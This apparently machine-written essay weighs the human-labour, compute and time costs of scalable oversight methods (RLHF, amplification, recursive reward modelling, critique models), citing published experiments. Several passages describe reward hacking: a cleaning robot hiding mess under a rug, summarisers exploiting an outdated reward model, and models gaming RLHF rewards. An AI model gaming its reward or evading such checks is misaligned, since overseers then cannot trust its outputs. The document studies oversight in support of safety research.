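# Which resource should scalable oversight economize: human judgment, model compute or wall-clock time?

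## What oversight spends and what makes a resource the bottleneck

Scalable oversight is the effort to keep judging the work of AI systems accurately, with the resources available, as that work grows harder and more plentiful. Developers need these judgments to reward good outputs during training and to decide whether to allow particular actions when the model is in use. The judgments are recorded as labels, which can be ratings, verdicts of right or wrong, or preferences between two answers. Producing labels uses human judgment (the time and skill of the people who evaluate), model compute (the processing that trains and runs models) and wall-clock time (the time from start to finish, however many people or machines work in parallel). Most proposals save one of these resources by using more of another, so the choice of proposal depends on which resource is in short supply.

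### Too costly to judge, or too hard

The original definition of scalable oversight comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists five research problems about accidents in machine learning. Its running example is a robot that cleans an office. The designers would like to reward the robot according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but nobody can spend that long on every training example. They instead use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot that learns from visible dirt alone can earn reward by hiding the mess under a rug.

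Amodei and colleagues proposed making better use of a "limited oversight budget" by combining a few thorough evaluations with many less demanding, imperfect ones. They framed this as a variant of reinforcement learning, the method that trains a system by rewarding what it does well. In their variant, the system sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, although its performance on all of them counts. A first experiment might reveal the reward on a random 10% of attempts and check whether the system learns nearly as fast as it would with all of them. In the version they found most interesting, the system picks which attempts people score, and the aim is to economize on both "number of feedback requests and total training time". The proposal therefore already treated both human judgment and elapsed time as resources to save.

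Later definitions often describe a harder problem. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) expresses the field's usual assumption mathematically, treating our true preferences as a function that is hard for people to compute and easy for an AI. A survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), lists the expense of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate as two separate difficulties. More money or hours would solve the first but might not help with the second.

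In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, the AI safety researcher Shlegeris (2024) argued that the first difficulty is the central one. Typically, an AI takes a great many actions, and people could understand any one of them given enough time, but they can't spend that long on each. In an example from the discussion under the post, an AI agent is told to fix a bug, writes some code, runs tests and submits the change. A reviewer has to rate the change and make sure it doesn't open a security hole, which means understanding parts of the code base, the new tests and the purpose of the fix. The reviewer needs to know how good this fix is, but not what the best possible fix would be. This is ordinary work for one change, but doing it for thousands would take a great deal of reviewers' time.

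A developer in this position has to choose what Shlegeris calls a per-action oversight budget, meaning the amount of human labour to spend on each action. The budget determines how subtle a flaw the review can catch. If a flaw is so subtle that finding it would exhaust the whole project's funds, there is no practical difference between an unaffordable check and an impossible one. Shlegeris doubts that early transformative models, which may not be much smarter than people, will produce many such flaws. A review that used all the project's funds would probably catch their dangerous actions, but the few minutes of review that each action gets in practice could easily miss them.

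This argument weakens as the gap between models and people grows. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans on the assumption that AI capabilities will not stop at the human level. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as the gap widens, "especially at machine scale and speed", so they do not rely purely on human overseers. Still, part of the difficulty they describe comes from volume and pace, which are matters of quantity.

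Shlegeris also distinguishes two ways in which oversight of a given quality can fall short. Its throughput may be too low, so the budget does not buy enough labels, or its latency may be too high, so the labels arrive too late. Late labels leave agents idle waiting for approval and make training less effective when a model is learning from its own recent outputs. Hiring more reviewers raises throughput but does little for latency if each review takes one person three days, because even a hundred reviewers will need three days to reach the first verdict.

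The per-action budget depends on how many labels training requires. If larger models learn from fewer examples, developers may do better with a small number of very expensive labels. Mallen and Belrose (2024) measured this trade-off between quantity and quality in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*.

### What each scheme tries to save

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on human labels to predict how people would score an output, then trains the main model to score well on those predictions. This saves human judgment. In the experiments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and the reward model scored the rest.

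*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a scheme in which two models argue over an answer and a judge decides which is right. Debate requires less time and skill from the judge, who follows a single line of argument instead of every possible one, but it uses compute to run the debaters.

In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts for copies of a model to answer. The model then learns to imitate the combined result. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, meant it to save expert labour on questions too big for one person, though it takes many extra runs of the model.

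*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out recursive reward modelling, in which models trained on easier tasks help people evaluate outputs on harder ones. This saves human effort on each evaluation but uses compute for the helpers. It also uses wall-clock time, because each generation of helpers has to exist before the next can be trained.

Active learning saves labels by having people label the items that teach the model more. But Mallen and Belrose point out that when the choice of items depends on what a partly trained model is unsure about, people have to label them between two stages of training, which can slow the process considerably.

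An AI judge, a model that gives labels in place of a person, saves the most human judgment. All six approaches primarily save human judgment, and they use compute and time in its place. Compute and time can also substitute for each other. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, amplification needed about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training on correct answers, but took the same wall-clock time because a second machine generated the training data in parallel.

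### The bill and the limits

One sum puts the three resources on a common scale:

total cost = (human hours × wage) + (tokens × token price) + (elapsed time × cost of delay)

Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, and AI companies usually charge by the token. The cost of delay is what the developer loses for each hour of waiting, for instance through idle machines or a later release. A developer wants the smallest total cost that still meets a quality floor, which is a minimum accuracy for the labels. Each resource also has a cap: the hours available from people who can judge the work, the tokens available, and the days until the results are due.

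A cap is a binding constraint if loosening it would improve the result, and its shadow price is the improvement from one extra unit. Brown University's *Lecture 10* (2022) gives a small example that maximizes 3x + 5y, where x is at most 4, 2y is at most 12, 3x + 2y is at most 18, and neither x nor y is negative. The maximum is 36, at x = 2 and y = 6. Raising the first cap from 4 to 5 leaves the maximum at 36, because the best plan uses only 2 of the 4 units allowed, so that cap's shadow price is 0. Raising the second cap by one gives 37.5, and raising the third by one gives 37, so their shadow prices are 1.5 and 1.

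Shadow prices hold only over a certain range. A tutorial from MIT OpenCourseWare describes a toolmaker with 10 days of labour for gathering stones. An eleventh day would raise profit from 160 to 170 shekels, but a twelfth would add nothing, because by then customer demand and delivery time would be the limits. Extra reviewers likewise help only until something else runs short. The cost sum above already charges a wage for every human hour. In such a case, as *The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price* explains, the shadow price is the most it is worth paying on top of the ordinary price.

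This distinction affects how to interpret reported savings. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye and Lyu, 2026) starts with a fixed budget of human labels and directs more of them to the tasks where AI predictions need the most correction. This method matched the accuracy of an even allocation with up to 22.7% fewer labels. A firm that has run out of reviewers can use the freed labels on other tasks, while a firm whose reviewers have spare hours only saves some wages.

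Researchers disagree about which limit binds in practice. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that human capacity to verify is the binding constraint on growth in an economy of AI agents. In their model, the cost of verifying a task is the expert's wage times the wait until the true outcome is known, divided by the expert's experience. A compiler error appears in milliseconds, while a bad venture investment becomes apparent after years. The model multiplies wage by delay, whereas the sum above adds them. A slow outcome therefore makes verification expensive even if the checking itself takes minutes, because someone remains answerable for the result the whole time. Their expression omits compute, so the human bottleneck follows in part from how they set up the model.

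A co-founder of Transluce, an organisation that builds tools for overseeing AI, takes the opposite view in *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding*. The post argues that most oversight consists of a hard search followed by an easy check. Finding a case in which a coding assistant inserts malware is hard, for example, but confirming one is easy, so compute can do the searching and people's hours go further. A commenter objected that some faults, such as tricks that fool expert programmers, remain hard to confirm even after someone has found them. The disagreement is about how often the check is easy. More compute eases the limit on human time when it is, but otherwise the extra findings only lengthen the queue for human review.

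### Ten thousand outputs

Suppose a developer needs labels on 10,000 outputs, and a person paid $50 an hour takes 10 minutes to label each one. The job takes 1,667 hours of work and costs about $83,000, or $8.33 per output. Fifty people working in parallel would each work about 33 hours and finish on the fifth eight-hour day. An AI judge that uses 20,000 tokens per output would use 200 million tokens in total. At $10 per million tokens, that costs $2,000, or 20 cents per output.

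Now suppose each working hour of delay costs $1,000. The developer has approval to pay for 3,000 hours of review but can find only 50 people who know the subject. Human review then costs $83,000 in wages and $33,000 in delay. Wages make up more than 70% of the bill, but raising the approved hours to 4,000 would change nothing because the job needs only 1,667. A fifty-first reviewer would not change the total wages, since the same work would be split among more people, but would bring the finish forward by about 39 minutes, saving about $650. The developer could pay up to that much, on top of the wage, to recruit the extra person. If delay cost nothing and there were no deadline, the extra reviewer would be worth nothing. A lower wage would still cut the bill, so the largest expense is worth examining, but the developer can't tell from its size which cap to raise.

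Comparing $83,000 with $2,000 ignores any difference in label quality. If the AI judge's labels fall below the quality floor, the developer can't use the $2,000 plan. In a mixed plan, people might recheck a tenth of the outputs, which would take 167 hours and add about $8,300. Counting only wages and tokens, this kind of plan stays cheaper than full human review until people have to recheck about 98% of the outputs. That calculation assumes the developer knows which labels to distrust. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI systems used to check other AI systems can have the same blind spots. If both systems miss an error, nobody has a reason to recheck that output.

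## Reward models trained on human comparisons, from 2017 to the present

Developers pay once for each human comparison used to train a reward model, and can then use the model millions of times. Christiano and colleagues published the first full account of this method's costs with their 2017 experiments, in which the labour for one task cost about as much as the compute. The balance has shifted since then. People now compare longer and harder outputs, the models are far larger, and developers have learned that a reward model loses accuracy as the system it scores changes.

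### The first accounts

The 2017 experiments trained systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games without seeing the score. Three processes ran asynchronously. In the first, the policy (the network that chooses actions) played and learned to maximize predicted reward. The second picked pairs of one- to two-second clips from that play and sent them to a person, who chose the better clip, declared a tie or marked the pair as impossible to compare. The third refitted the reward model to the comparisons and passed the new version back to the policy. The policy could therefore keep playing while the person looked at clips.

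The reward model turns these choices into numbers with a standard formula for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

R_A is the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A, and R_B is the sum over clip B. If the sums are equal, each clip has a 50% chance of being the person's choice. If one sum is higher by 1, that clip has a 73% chance. Fitting adjusts the predictions to make people's choices as likely as possible, allowing for a 10% chance that a person answers at random. The fitted model then predicts a reward for every step of play, although people didn't label individual steps.

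On the robot tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons performed almost as well as policies trained on the true score. Results on the Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. At the racing game Enduro, the policy trained on human labels did better than the one trained on the true score, because labellers rewarded any progress towards passing a car. At Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, so each task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

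A footnote in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) gives the cost of one Atari run. Training took about a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor (GPU), which cost about $700 a month, so the compute cost roughly $25. Providing 5,000 labels took about five hours of human labour, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Without a reward model, people would have had to judge all 50 million steps of training. Each comparison covered 50 steps, so this would have required a million comparisons, which would take about 1,000 hours and cost $7,250 at the same pace and wage.

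Once the labour bill was down to $36, halving the number of labels would have saved $18 out of $61. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing labels further already brought diminishing returns, because compute cost about as much as labour. That conclusion depends on the wage. At $50 an hour, the same five hours would cost $250, ten times as much as the compute, and reducing labels would still have been worthwhile. Labelling did not determine how long the run took, since the five hours fitted within a day of training. The instructions told contractors to wait a minute and refresh the page if the server ran out of clips.

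### When to ask, and what to show

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time to see what each contributed. When they gathered about the same number of labels but did so entirely at the start of training, the results were poor. The policy kept reaching situations that the early clips did not cover, and the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

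The full method therefore spread its labels throughout training, at a decreasing rate. For Atari, the reward model learned from only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones carried enough weight. Contractors worked at uneven rates, which could concentrate the labels in narrow stretches of play. The researchers suggest this as one reason why human labels often worked only as well as a set of synthetic labels 40% smaller, generated by a program from the true score.

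They also tried to make each label more informative. Three reward models, each fitted to a different sample of the comparisons, predicted the winner for ten times as many pairs as the person would see. The person then compared the pairs on which the predictions differed most. On some tasks this worked less well than choosing pairs at random. The researchers called disagreement a crude measure and would have preferred to estimate in advance how informative each answer would be. Later work on active learning studies this problem.

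Labellers needed a while to understand even a very short clip, and beyond that point the time they took grew in proportion to the clip's length. The reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. The researchers chose the shortest length at which labelling time was proportional to clip length, which makes better use of labellers' time than minimizing the number of comparisons.

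### Longer outputs and larger models

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to language models that summarize Reddit posts. Labellers first wrote down what each of two summaries seemed to mean, without seeing the post, and then compared the summaries. The team collected 64,832 comparisons and reported that the training set took "thousands of labeler hours". If that means 2,000 hours, about the lowest figure the phrase allows, each comparison took nearly two minutes, about thirty times as long as comparing a pair of Atari clips.

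Compute had grown as well. Reinforcement learning for the largest summarizer, which had 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), used about 320 GPU-days, compared with one for an Atari run. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, 320 GPU-days cost about $15,000. Two thousand hours of labour at the minimum wage would cost about the same, so labour and compute costs had grown at roughly the same rate. At a higher wage, or with more than 2,000 hours, labour would cost more than compute.

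Stiennon and colleagues also found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. A developer who is short of labellers could therefore use a larger reward model instead, within limits. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used a reward model of 6 billion parameters to train a policy of 175 billion. This saved a lot of compute, and training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

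OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3, to follow instructions. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked between 4 and 9 model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking 9 answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, but these overlap so much that they provide less information than 36 separate ones would. The reinforcement learning stage then used 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

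That stage took 60 petaflop/s-days for the largest model, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Training on the human-written examples took another 4.9, bringing the total to 1.8% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. The labels could also save compute by making a much smaller model good enough. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has more than a hundred times as many.

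### Reward models that go out of date

Language models can fail in a way similar to the endless rallies in Pong. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarizers, each optimized more strongly against the same reward model. Labellers liked the summaries better at first and then worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The reward model had been trained on a narrow range of summaries, and its scores stopped being useful as the summarizers' outputs moved outside that range. A penalty for moving too far from the original model limits the problem. New labels extend the range in which the reward model is accurate, but they require more labour and time.

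Meta paid for fresh labels when it trained its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons, collected in weekly batches. Before each new round of tuning, people compared answers from the latest version of the model, because the reward model's accuracy could fall quickly on outputs unlike those it had seen. On Meta's helpfulness comparisons, the Open Assistant project's reward model picked the answer people preferred 53.8% of the time, close to chance, while Meta's own did so 63.2% of the time. This gap supports the case for fresh labels, though some of it may come from differences between the two networks.

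Faster computers don't shorten the time people need to label data in each round. One step of reinforcement learning on the largest Llama 2 model took about 330 seconds, and Meta ran 200 to 400 steps, so this stage lasted between 18 and 37 hours. A week of labelling is several times longer. Stiennon and colleagues had deliberately accepted a similar delay. Earlier researchers had collected labels continuously during training and found that labellers judged quality differently than they did. Stiennon's team switched to collecting labels in large batches, alternating with retraining, and kept in close contact with its labellers.

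Meta's reward models were still improving with more labels after Meta had collected over a million. An extra label therefore had a positive shadow price, in the terms of the previous section. In the 2017 experiments, by contrast, using fewer labels would hardly have reduced the total cost.

The comparisons had also become more demanding. Meta's examples averaged about 800 tokens, including the earlier turns of the conversation, compared with 371 for the Reddit summaries. Better models may also give labellers harder choices. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, agreement with the researchers ranged from about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest pairs to 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest. The hardest pairs each contained two summaries from the same trained policy.

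Old labels keep some of their value. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training for Meta's next generation of models, with new preference labels in each. Meta trained the reward model on all the labels available at the time, but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

### Reused labels and expert labels

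Several recent reports describe reward models built largely on existing labels. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), on a family of reasoning models, lists 82,000 preference pairs, including 10,000 from the public dataset HelpSteer2 and 40,000 from another, HelpSteer3. The developers made additional pairs by having a strong model write a bad answer and a weaker model write a good one.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) combines HelpSteer3 with votes from a public website where users compare chatbots, and with synthetic safety examples. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses this mixture, but a 235-billion-parameter model judges every pair of answers to a prompt, which would make 120 comparisons for 16 answers. The developers get more out of a fixed set of human labels by using more compute on each judgment. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) also uses a reward model at an earlier stage, to select the best of several candidate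 answers as training examples.

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) goes further, with an Amazon recipe that uses no new human annotation. The first stage, which trains the model on example answers, ran on 512 GPUs, and the reinforcement learning stages ran on 8 to 32 machines. The early reinforcement learning stages mostly reward results that a program can check, such as correct answers and working code. RLHF comes last because its reward is the easiest to game, and starting it late gives the model less time to exploit it.

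RLHF still raised the score on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6 to 53.0. But the recipe relies on public data and open-source components, so other organizations had already supplied some of the human judgment. Its success shows that a developer can do without new labels when suitable ones exist, though they are less likely to exist for a new kind of task.

Long specialist outputs are one such case. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts with at least a master's degree compared pairs of long research reports. Each recorded preference required at least three of them to read both reports. Whether an AI judge could replace these experts depends on how closely it agrees with them.

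The compute for this part of training can be small by comparison. *EngGPT2* (2026) puts the full training of a language model at about 250,000 GPU-hours and €500,000. Post-training, the fine-tuning and alignment done after the model has learned from large amounts of text, took about 4,000 of those hours, or €8,000 at the same rate. At €50 an hour, €8,000 would buy 160 hours of expert reading, enough for about 107 preferences if three experts each spent half an hour on every pair of reports.

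### Costs outside the published figures

The $36 in the 2017 footnote covers only the time people spent choosing between clips. The instructions also asked contractors to play each Atari game for five minutes before they started. The researchers labelled two of the robot tasks themselves, citing time constraints, and gave all the feedback for new behaviours such as backflips. At $50 an hour, one hour of a researcher's time would cost more than the $36.

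Recruiting and supervising labellers took more work as the projects grew. Stiennon and colleagues hired through a freelancing platform and two labelling companies, paid newcomers to complete a training exercise, and kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers. They answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the weakest labellers. They mention "significant researcher time" but do not give the hours. Ouyang and colleagues tested applicants before hiring them and kept the team small to make communication easier. They say data and compute together cost a fraction of what GPT-3 cost, but do not give the cost of the labour. Meta found that example answers from different vendors could lead to markedly different model performance.

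Checking quality uses up labels too. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10% to 20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool, which let them measure agreement. Taking the most common answer from three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. They still usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same to save money.

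*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use remembered information, discarded 151 of its 972 judgments, so it had to collect about 18% more than it kept. When ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. Its main tests used only the pairs with a strong preference, which reduced the usable data further.

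Published reports don't always show such losses. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers describe their training data, found it unclear whether several cleaning steps reported for Llama 3 applied to the preference labels or only to the example answers.

Compute figures have similar gaps. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports elapsed time, about nine days for post-training, instead of a single dollar figure. The final reinforcement learning runs for the first version of its largest reasoning model took about five days, including at least one day lost to instability. The developers also ran each stage several times to find good settings, because post-training has less theory to guide it than initial training. Evaluating the intermediate versions took a growing share of the compute because reasoning models write such long answers. A count of GPU-hours for the final run alone would omit the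 lost time, the repeated runs and the evaluations.

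## Amplification and recursive reward modelling, with the book-summary experiment

A reward model reduces the number of judgments people make, but people must still be able to make the ones that remain. This is a problem when a single judgment takes many hours, such as judging a summary of a novel, or when nobody could make it alone. Amplification and recursive reward modelling divide the work into parts that people can judge, and leave the rest to models. The human hours they save depend on how many parts people must judge and how much a mistake in one part damages the whole.

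### The cost of a tree of questions

Christiano and colleagues illustrate amplification with the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. Waiting to see how a design works out would take about ten years, and a quick human opinion might be far from the best possible. A person could instead ask how useful each design is, what it costs and what could go wrong. Each of these questions splits into narrower ones, down to details such as average speeds and interest rates.

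Suppose each question splits into q parts and the splitting continues for d levels. The bottom level then has q^d questions. With q = 5 and d = 4, the bottom level has 625 questions and the whole tree has 781. If people spent 10 minutes on each question in the tree, answering the original one would take 130 hours of human work. One more level would raise this to 3,906 questions and 651 hours.

Amplification never works out the whole tree. It trains a main model to answer questions and a second model to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers. Four processes run at the same time:

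1. The person takes a question, asks several subquestions, gets an answer to each from the current main model, and writes a final answer.
2. The second model learns from records of these sessions to predict the person's decisions.
3. The second model takes the person's place and, with the main model answering the subquestions, produces answers to many more questions.
4. The main model learns to give those answers directly.

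At the start, the main model answers at random, so only questions the person can answer unaided get good answers. The main model learns from those answers, which lets the person answer slightly harder questions with its help, and the process repeats. If all goes well, the final model approximates the answers an exponentially large team of copies of the person would give.

People handle only one split at a time, and the number they have to provide depends on how hard splitting is to imitate. If 2,000 questions from each level were enough, the example's five levels would need 10,000 splits, or 1,667 hours. In that time, people working out whole trees could answer 13 questions. A sixth level would take another 333 hours once, whereas it would add 521 hours to every tree worked out in full. Human time therefore grows in proportion to the depth of the tree instead of exponentially. *An overview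 of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) notes that, in practice, the step in which a person answers with the model's help doesn't always need an actual person.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems. In one, the model is given a rule that rearranges 64 items and must find where an item ends up after up to 63 applications. To apply the rule 32 times, one can apply it 16 times and then 16 more. Continuing to split each half gives 2⁵ = 32 single applications. The other problems included finding the shortest path through a network and evaluating a chain of definitions.

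A short program, rather than a person, split the questions, and the system called it between 6,000 and 24,000 times per problem. Ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples to reach similar accuracy. If each split or answer took a person one minute, 24,000 splits would take 400 hours, and even 10 million answers would take about 167,000 hours. The system needed fewer labels but twice the compute per question, as mentioned earlier. Producing one training answer took between 3 and 10 calls to each model, but the system reused each answer about ten times, so producing answers took about as much compute as learning from them.

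These results show that a model can learn to solve problems from examples of how to split them, without anyone checking its final answers. But the researchers already knew how to split these problems, and a program did so without mistakes. The experiments therefore give no evidence about whether people can split messy real questions. Christiano and colleagues also expect realistic tasks to need many more examples.

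### Helpers for people who judge

In recursive reward modelling, people judge finished outputs instead of splitting questions. A developer first uses an ordinary reward model to train an agent on a task simple enough for people to judge unaided. That agent then helps people judge a second agent's outputs on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. Leike and colleagues give the example of training an agent to write a fantasy novel. Other agents could help people judge the novel by summarizing the plot, checking the grammar and describing how the characters develop, which are all simpler tasks than writing the book.

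The scheme assumes that evaluating an outcome is usually easier than producing it. This is true of many puzzles, such as finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once, which can take an extremely long time even though checking a proposed trip is quick. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer is as hard as working it out. They argue that it holds if the agent also has to explain its answer, because an explanation is typically easier to check than to produce.

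The total human time is the number of labels at each level times the hours per label, summed over all levels. Suppose a developer needs 1,000 judgments of novels and each novel takes 10 hours to read, for a total of 10,000 hours without help. If a plot summary cuts each judgment to 30 minutes, the judgments take 500 hours. Training the summarizer on 2,000 labels of 15 minutes each takes another 500 hours, so the total is 1,000 hours, a tenth of the time needed without help.

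If the assumption fails, and a labeller can tell whether a plot summary is faithful only by reading the novel, each of the 2,000 labels for the summarizer takes 10 hours. The total then rises to 20,500 hours, more than twice the time needed to judge the novels directly. Unreliable helpers also reduce the saving. If the assumption holds but people read a fifth of the novels in full to guard against bad summaries, this adds 2,000 hours and triples the total from 1,000 to 3,000.

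The helpers also have to cover every aspect of the novel that matters, because the new agent may do anything with an aspect that no helper assesses. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list of things to check and another look for omissions, which would use more compute and training to protect human judgment.

### Errors across levels

Leike and colleagues left open whether small mistakes by one agent lead to larger ones in the next. Suppose, as a simple worst case, that the final answer is right only if all 781 questions in the tree are answered correctly, and that mistakes are independent. If each question is answered correctly 99.9% of the time, the final answer is right 46% of the time. At 99%, it is right about once in 2,500 attempts.

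More human time can recover some of this accuracy. If three people did each step and the majority decided, a 1% error rate would fall to 0.03% and the final answer would be right 79% of the time, but the work would take three times as many human hours. Voting only corrects mistakes that are made independently, so adding more copies of a model would not correct a blind spot they all share.

Mistakes do less damage in real trees, because a later step can drop or correct an earlier mistake. In the toy experiments, accuracy at each level was only slightly lower than at the level below. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that call themselves on subtasks, identifies another safeguard. The model discards its working on a subtask once it has an answer, so a mistake in that working can affect other subtasks only if it changes the answer.

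Adding levels can make oversight more or less reliable. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models a chain in which a weak trusted AI oversees a stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step, so three steps at 90% each give 73%. A longer chain makes each step safer by narrowing the gap in ability, but it also adds steps that could fail. The best number of steps balances these two effects, and a developer with plenty of compute would gain nothing by adding more.

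### Summarizing whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) applied these ideas to a task that takes people more than a day of work. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize whole books, mostly novels, that averaged over 100,000 words. The models could read only 2,048 tokens at once, so they couldn't read a whole book in one pass.

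A fixed program split each book into about 200 sections of around 600 tokens, so the splitting took no human time. The model summarized each section, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book, usually after three rounds of combining. For later passages, the model's input also included summaries of the preceding text.

The labellers wrote example summaries and compared pairs of model summaries for individual pieces of this tree. Their times show how much shorter the pieces were than the whole task:

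| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Read one section and write a summary | 6.5 minutes |
| Compare two summaries of a section, with three comparisons per reading | 1.8 minutes |
| Write a summary, or make three comparisons, across all levels of the tree | 10 to 15 minutes |
| Read a whole book and write a summary | over 13 hours |

A whole book therefore took over 50 times as long as a typical piece. Wu and colleagues collected about 100,000 labels and estimate that the same hours would have produced summaries of at most 2,000 whole books.

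Splitting the task saved time only because the model filled in most of the tree, so people could label one piece without having done the others. At 6.5 minutes each, 200 sections would take a person nearly 22 hours, and the 20 or so summaries at the next level would take at least 3 more. Working through the tree by hand would therefore take about twice as long as reading the book.

The team then tested the models on the 40 most popular books of 2020. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the models' summaries. The 80 readings took over 13 hours each, or more than 1,000 hours in total, so to test the scheme, people had to do the work it was meant to spare them. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and over 15% scored 5, a score some human summaries also received. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human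 ones. Many read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* didn't mention his presidency.

Scores were also significantly lower for whole books than for any of the separate pieces, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating at each level. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model saw too little of the chapter and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Labellers at the next level could not catch such a mistake because, to keep their task short, they judged each summary only against the text the model had been given. Wu and colleagues would have liked to let them consult the book where the summaries seemed confusing, but this would have made the labelling harder and complicated the software.

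Once the team had 10,000 to 20,000 written summaries, collecting more comparisons between summaries improved the model far more than collecting more written ones, and took about a third of the time. For short sections, judging summaries did take less human effort than writing them, as Leike and colleagues had assumed.

### Training one level at a time

Each level of the tree takes its input from the level below, so the order of training matters. Wu and colleagues first trained on the opening sections of books. Once those summaries looked reasonable, they added the first summary that combined them, and only later trained on the whole tree. They did not want to use labellers' time on upper levels while the summaries below were still poor. Labellers also agreed less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so labels collected too early were worse.

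This order takes wall-clock time. Suppose each of four levels takes a week to label and two days to train. Completing them one after another takes 36 days. More labellers could shorten the labelling, but the training would still take eight days. Each round also changes the summaries that the next level receives, so earlier labels for that level describe inputs the model no longer produces. Reward models go out of date for the same reason.

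Leike and colleagues suggest training all the agents together, which also helps each one learn from the inputs it will actually receive. The amplification experiments used joint training, starting with easier problems. Joint training saves elapsed time but uses more human judgment, since people label some upper-level work before the lower levels are good enough to support it. In the toy experiments, the extra labelling required no human judgment because a program did it.

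The upper levels in the book experiment also may not have needed their own labels. Models trained only on the first branch of each tree summarized whole books about as well as models trained on the full tree, and the last large full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues could not explain the decline and did not rule out a bug. If the result is typical, labels for upper levels add almost no value, and a developer could save both the labelling work and the time spent waiting for it.

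### Model critiques for human reviewers

Most later work has tested a single step of this process, in which a model points out possible flaws and a person judges them. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked labellers to list the flaws in summaries up to a paragraph long. Labellers who saw eight critiques by a model found about 50% more flaws. When another labeller had planted a flaw, those who saw critiques found it 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those who didn't.

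The help did not noticeably change how long the reviews took, so labellers found more flaws in the same time. It also did not seem to make them careless. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the flaws listed with help to be valid, compared with 73% of those listed without it. But Saunders and colleagues found that even their large models could often tell a poor answer from a good one without being able to say what was wrong with it, and larger models did not close this gap between detecting flaws and describing them.

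Computer code takes longer to review. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors with a median of five years' Python experience took about 50 minutes to review each answer, which costs about $42 at $50 an hour. CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticize code, caught substantially more planted bugs than the contractors did, but it also reported more bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false reports, so the human time mainly went into removing false alarms.

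Training the critic took months of labelling, in which contractors planted bugs and ranked critiques, but it saved compute. McAleese and colleagues estimate that a model without this training would need about 30 times as much initial training to miss as few bugs.

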